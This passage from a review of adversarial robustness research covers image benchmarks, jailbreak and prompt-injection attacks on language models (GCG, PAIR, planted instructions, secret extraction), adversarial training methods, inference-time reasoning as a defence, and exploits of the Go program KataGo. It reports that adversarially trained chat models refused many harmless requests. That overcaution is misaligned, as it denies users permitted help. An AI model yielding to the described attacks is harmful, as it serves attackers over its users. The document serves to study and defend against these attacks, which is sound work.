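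Showing that one task is intrinsically harder than another requires a lower bound on the first task's optimal error that exceeds an upper bound on the second's. The known lower bound for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius is zero, and none of the leaderboard results provides a lower bound for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

Some tasks can be ranked by difficulty without training a model. On a given dataset and in a given norm, robustness to a larger perturbation radius is at least as hard to achieve as robustness to a smaller one. Merging classes can't make a task harder, because a classifier that resists attacks on 100 classes still resists them when some of those classes are merged. These arguments don't establish how large the differences in difficulty are.

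### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would change one property of the task at a time. Researchers could isolate the effect of the number of images by cutting CIFAR-10 to 500 per class and comparing it with the full set. They could then test the effect of content by comparing that reduced set with ten classes from CIFAR-100, which also have 500 images each. They could test the effect of the number of labels by training on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes and again with the dataset's 20 broader groups.

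Each comparison would use the same architecture, radius, training compute and tuning budget, with generators trained only on the images available for that task. It would report clean error and boundary error separately over a range of radii. If a gap between tasks closed when the comparison was repeated with larger networks and more compute, it was due to the methods. A persistent gap would only suggest that one task is inherently harder, because every method tried may share a weakness.

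No published study appears to have done all of this. Pan and Yao's benchmark came close in method by using one protocol for several datasets, but CIFAR-10 still had ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100.

Kang and colleagues' references allow another partly matched comparison. They cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 with the same type of attack and the same radii.

| Radius (out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
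|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 81.6% | 71.3% | 46.5% | 23.1% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |

ImageNet-100 has ten times as many classes and images 49 times as large, but accuracy on it is only 4.4 points lower at 8/255, a smaller gap than the 6.4 points at 1/255. On both datasets, accuracy at 8/255 is about 79% of what it is at the smallest radius. The gap becomes clearly larger only at 32/255.

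The networks and the amounts of training data still differ, and the attack may be weaker on ImageNet-100, where a wrong class picked at random from 99 is often very unlike the right one. But most of the gap between these two datasets at the radii researchers normally use is already present when the attacker can barely change the image.

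## Evidence from language models and game-playing systems

Images suit robustness research well because pixel values vary smoothly, a norm limits how much an attacker can change, and each photograph has one label. Text has none of these advantages. Board games have discrete moves, but their rules define exactly what an opponent may do and who has won. Results from text and games therefore help to separate what is specific to images from what is common to neural networks.

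### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Attackers can replace one token with another, but they can't shift a token by 8/255 as they could a pixel value. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and an attacker may add ten of them to a message, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible additions, with no intermediate values between them.

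The gradient can still suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to test them. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard automated search, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token changes, runs the model on several hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate that a single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. By comparison, ten PGD steps on an image take 20 passes through the network.

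The set of allowed changes is also hard to define. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that image researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image because turning a cat into a dog is not an interesting attack. For language models, a rule such as "never give harmful instructions" applies to every input, so there is no original meaning to preserve, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Success is hard to define too, and the language model that usually judges whether an answer is harmful can be wrong. Automated searches find stronger attacks than people do on image classifiers, but people still find the strongest attacks on language models.

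Some of the theory for images therefore doesn't apply to language models. Computing an optimal robust error or certifying a model requires a list of allowed changes and a correct answer for each. Inflated scores are still a problem, and several language-model defences have proved weaker under adaptive tests than their designers reported. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that independent researchers will catch fewer such errors than they did with images, because attacks on language models cost much more to run.

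### Adversarial training on word embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers directly. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type them, but because they can vary smoothly, the attack can adjust them with gradient steps. Their method, CAT, trains a chat model as follows.

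1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer from a dataset.
2. Use ten gradient steps to shift the request's embeddings, within an ℓ2 limit, so that the harmful answer becomes more likely.
3. Update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the shifted request.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

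A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The table shows results for two small models. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the conversation score is out of 10. PAIR is an attack that uses a second language model to reword the request. Lower success rates are better for both attacks.

| Model | MMLU | Conversation | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
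|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Robustness to changes that cannot be typed carried over to attacks in real text, though unevenly. CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on both models but barely affected PAIR's. Each attack figure comes from only 40 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the preference-based training without attacks, GCG's success changed by only 2.5 points, so the gain came from the attacks, not the extra training. In a preliminary test, training with one attack step instead of ten worked about as well, much as single-step training does on images when it avoids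 collapse.

Adversarial training lowers language models' ordinary performance, much as it lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean images. Larger perturbations during training generally made models more robust but less useful. A chat model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests, which standard tests can miss. After CAT, Phi-3-Mini refused a third of the harmless requests in the table, such as "Tell me a story", which were phrased like the harmful ones in the training data. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on real token changes, produced a model that scored 61.7% on MMLU but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. The standard MMLU test didn't reveal the problem because it doesn't use the model's usual chat format.

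R2D2 uses a shortened version of GCG that takes 2,570 passes through the model for each attack update, compared with 20 for CAT or CAPO. Its whole training run took about 300 times as much computation as CAPO's. Most of that difference comes from GCG's search, but R2D2 also trained on almost three times as many attacked examples.

Later researchers have tried to explain why embedding attacks help and to cover what they miss. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model and derives an error bound for attacks on the original inputs. The bound falls when training uses embedding attacks with a larger radius. *MixAT* (2025) mixes embedding attacks with some real changes to the text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves on embedding attacks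 alone at a similar running time. The same paper describes a result on attacks that add tokens to the end of a prompt, where the length of addition a model can withstand can grow with the square of the length used in training.

### Scaling text classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* so that they could study robustness without judging harmfulness. The tasks included detecting spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. In the main experiments, the attacker could only add ten tokens to the end of the text. On two tasks, this addition can't change the right answer, and on the others the team checked a sample by hand. The attack is therefore bounded and the correct label is known, roughly as with ℓ∞ limits on images.

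The experiments used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. After ordinary training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Even the smallest model classified 98% of clean spam examples correctly, so its errors under attack did not come from failing to learn the task.

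Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, so adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy as it did on CIFAR-10. These text tasks are easier, though, and the attacker could only append ten tokens, which left the original message intact.

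Training on one attack protected against some others. Models trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker search that doesn't use gradients. When the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens were at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Kang and colleagues found that protection against other attacks was similarly limited for images.

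Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computation. Larger models took more computation to attack at a given level of defence. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more computation than defending it, but none of the models in the study had reached that point. In practice, a defender trains the model once, while an attacker uses computation on each input.

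Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed data from eight of the Pythia models to find how much computation a defence needs to reduce the GCG attack's success rate on the spam task to 10%. The computation needed grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much for its defence. But training the larger model takes ten times as much computation, so the defence's share of the total falls, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

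The exponent may be too low, because the smallest model trained for 60 rounds against slowly strengthening attacks and the largest for only 5, which probably inflated the amount of training small models seemed to need. Among the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The result also depends on the training attack, since no model of any size reached the 10% target after training on random tokens instead of GCG. Mądry's FGSM-trained networks failed against PGD for a similar reason.

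The effect of size is less clear for chat models. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but those models had already had safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that larger ones took more effort to attack but weren't correspondingly more robust.

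### More computation at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and can use more or less computation on them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether using more computation makes OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for these tasks, and in the text experiments they didn't tell the models to expect an attack.

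| Task | What counts as a successful attack | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with a planted message | A particular wrong answer | Success generally fell towards zero |
| Questions answered from a web page with planted instructions | The model writes a planted word | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with a fixed set of known attacks | A harmful answer | Robustness rose almost steadily |
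| Harmful requests that an attacking model may rewrite | A harmful answer | Little evidence of benefit |
| Attacked photographs | A wrong class | Accuracy rose, but many errors remained |

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failure on rewritten requests mostly to ambiguity. A rewritten request may no longer break the model's rules, even if the grader still counts the answer as harmful. The same problem occurs with images when an attack changes a picture of a horse so that people see a dog.

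Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much computation it was using. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five computation levels and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, the average ranged from 15.6 to 16.8 and did not rise steadily. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a difference between the lowest and highest levels than of a smooth trend across all five.

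Extra reasoning helped much less against image attacks. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that photographs with adversarial perturbations of up to 16/255 fooled an o1 model 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest level of computation shown. The attacks had been computed for a different system, so attacks computed for o1 itself might have succeeded more often. McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input.

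To test this, researchers asked three vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training to describe a picture during a PGD attack designed to make them produce a particular sentence. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means a less successful attack. The instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model but barely changed it for the moderately robust one (7.0 and 7.2). The attack on the model with no adversarial training succeeded despite the instruction. They ran each test only twice, but in a separate experiment a reasoning model likewise gained little from longer reasoning until they adversarially trained the part that processes images. On images, then, computation at answer time supplements adversarial training but doesn't replace it.

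Smaller open models show a similar split between tasks. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, one model ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%, and avoided revealing a secret contained in its prompt 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

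The benefit also depends on whether the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted unwanted content anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. If the attacker wants a secret, its appearance in the reasoning is already a leak, but a planted instruction may do no harm if the model considers it and then ignores it.

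Studies from 2026 disagree about how much reasoning helps models respond safely to harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. In the shortest prompts, the rate of safe responses was 72% at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that turning reasoning on left the usual decision to refuse or comply unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. None of the four models tested improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A simple classifier could predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with up to 88% balanced accuracy.

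Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement, since reasoning helps more when the model must work out a request's purpose than when the purpose is clear from the start. The safe-response rates also cover only one kind of error, so part of that gain could come from refusing more often in general, the trade-off that Ri and colleagues measured.

Reasoning also helps models resist pressure unrelated to harmful content. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged the answers of nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most held to their answers significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The form of the reasoning may matter too. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that compress their reasoning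 into a few internal states are generally easier to attack than those that write it out, possibly because written steps give a model more chances to correct an early mistake.

### Superhuman Go programs

The winner of a game of Go is clear, whereas judges can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful. Go is finite, and the second player's bonus, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, includes a half point that rules out ties, so perfect play guarantees a win for one colour. One player's gain is the other's loss, so becoming harder to exploit need not conflict with playing well. In games where the players share a score, an adversary can succeed just by sabotaging that score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which a standard adversary reduced every program's score to zero by collecting no coins, which revealed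 nothing about the programs' weaknesses.

In 2022, the strongest open Go program, KataGo, was already superhuman, but an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 97% of their games. The opponent won by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large ring-shaped groups of stones. That opponent was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat, so KataGo's losses were avoidable.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun, starts a small share of the program's practice games (at first 0.08%) from positions that contain the ring-shaped groups. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the program against its latest opponent and training the opponent to beat the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision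 transformer, in case convolutions were the source of the weakness.

Each defence then faced opponents trained specifically against it. These opponents could query the defended program's network but had no access to its weights. The table also gives the number of positions the defended program searched before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it searches about 64 or more positions per move.

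| Defence | Positions searched | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponents took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. The one that won 91% of its games used 6% as much as its victim, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. The opponent that won 42% of its games against the deepest search used 26%.

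Searching more positions during play is like reasoning for longer in a language model, and it helped against some opponents. The opponent that won 81% of games against the second defence when that defence searched 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. Other opponents still won often at 65,536, so extra computation during play made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

As with image classifiers, training against a known attack worked against that attack, but new attacks still succeeded. After each of the nine rounds, the program usually won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had just trained against. The next opponent then found another version of the ring-shaped trap. People find these versions similar and about equally easy to handle, but the program did not generalise well from one to the next. Searching for attacks took 18 times as much computation as training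 against them. In ten-step PGD training on images, the attack takes about seven times as much computation as the weight update.

The transformer's failure shows that convolutions are not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that trains mainly by playing against itself rarely faces strategies it wouldn't choose. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, but this would require a much more efficient way to find varied attacks.
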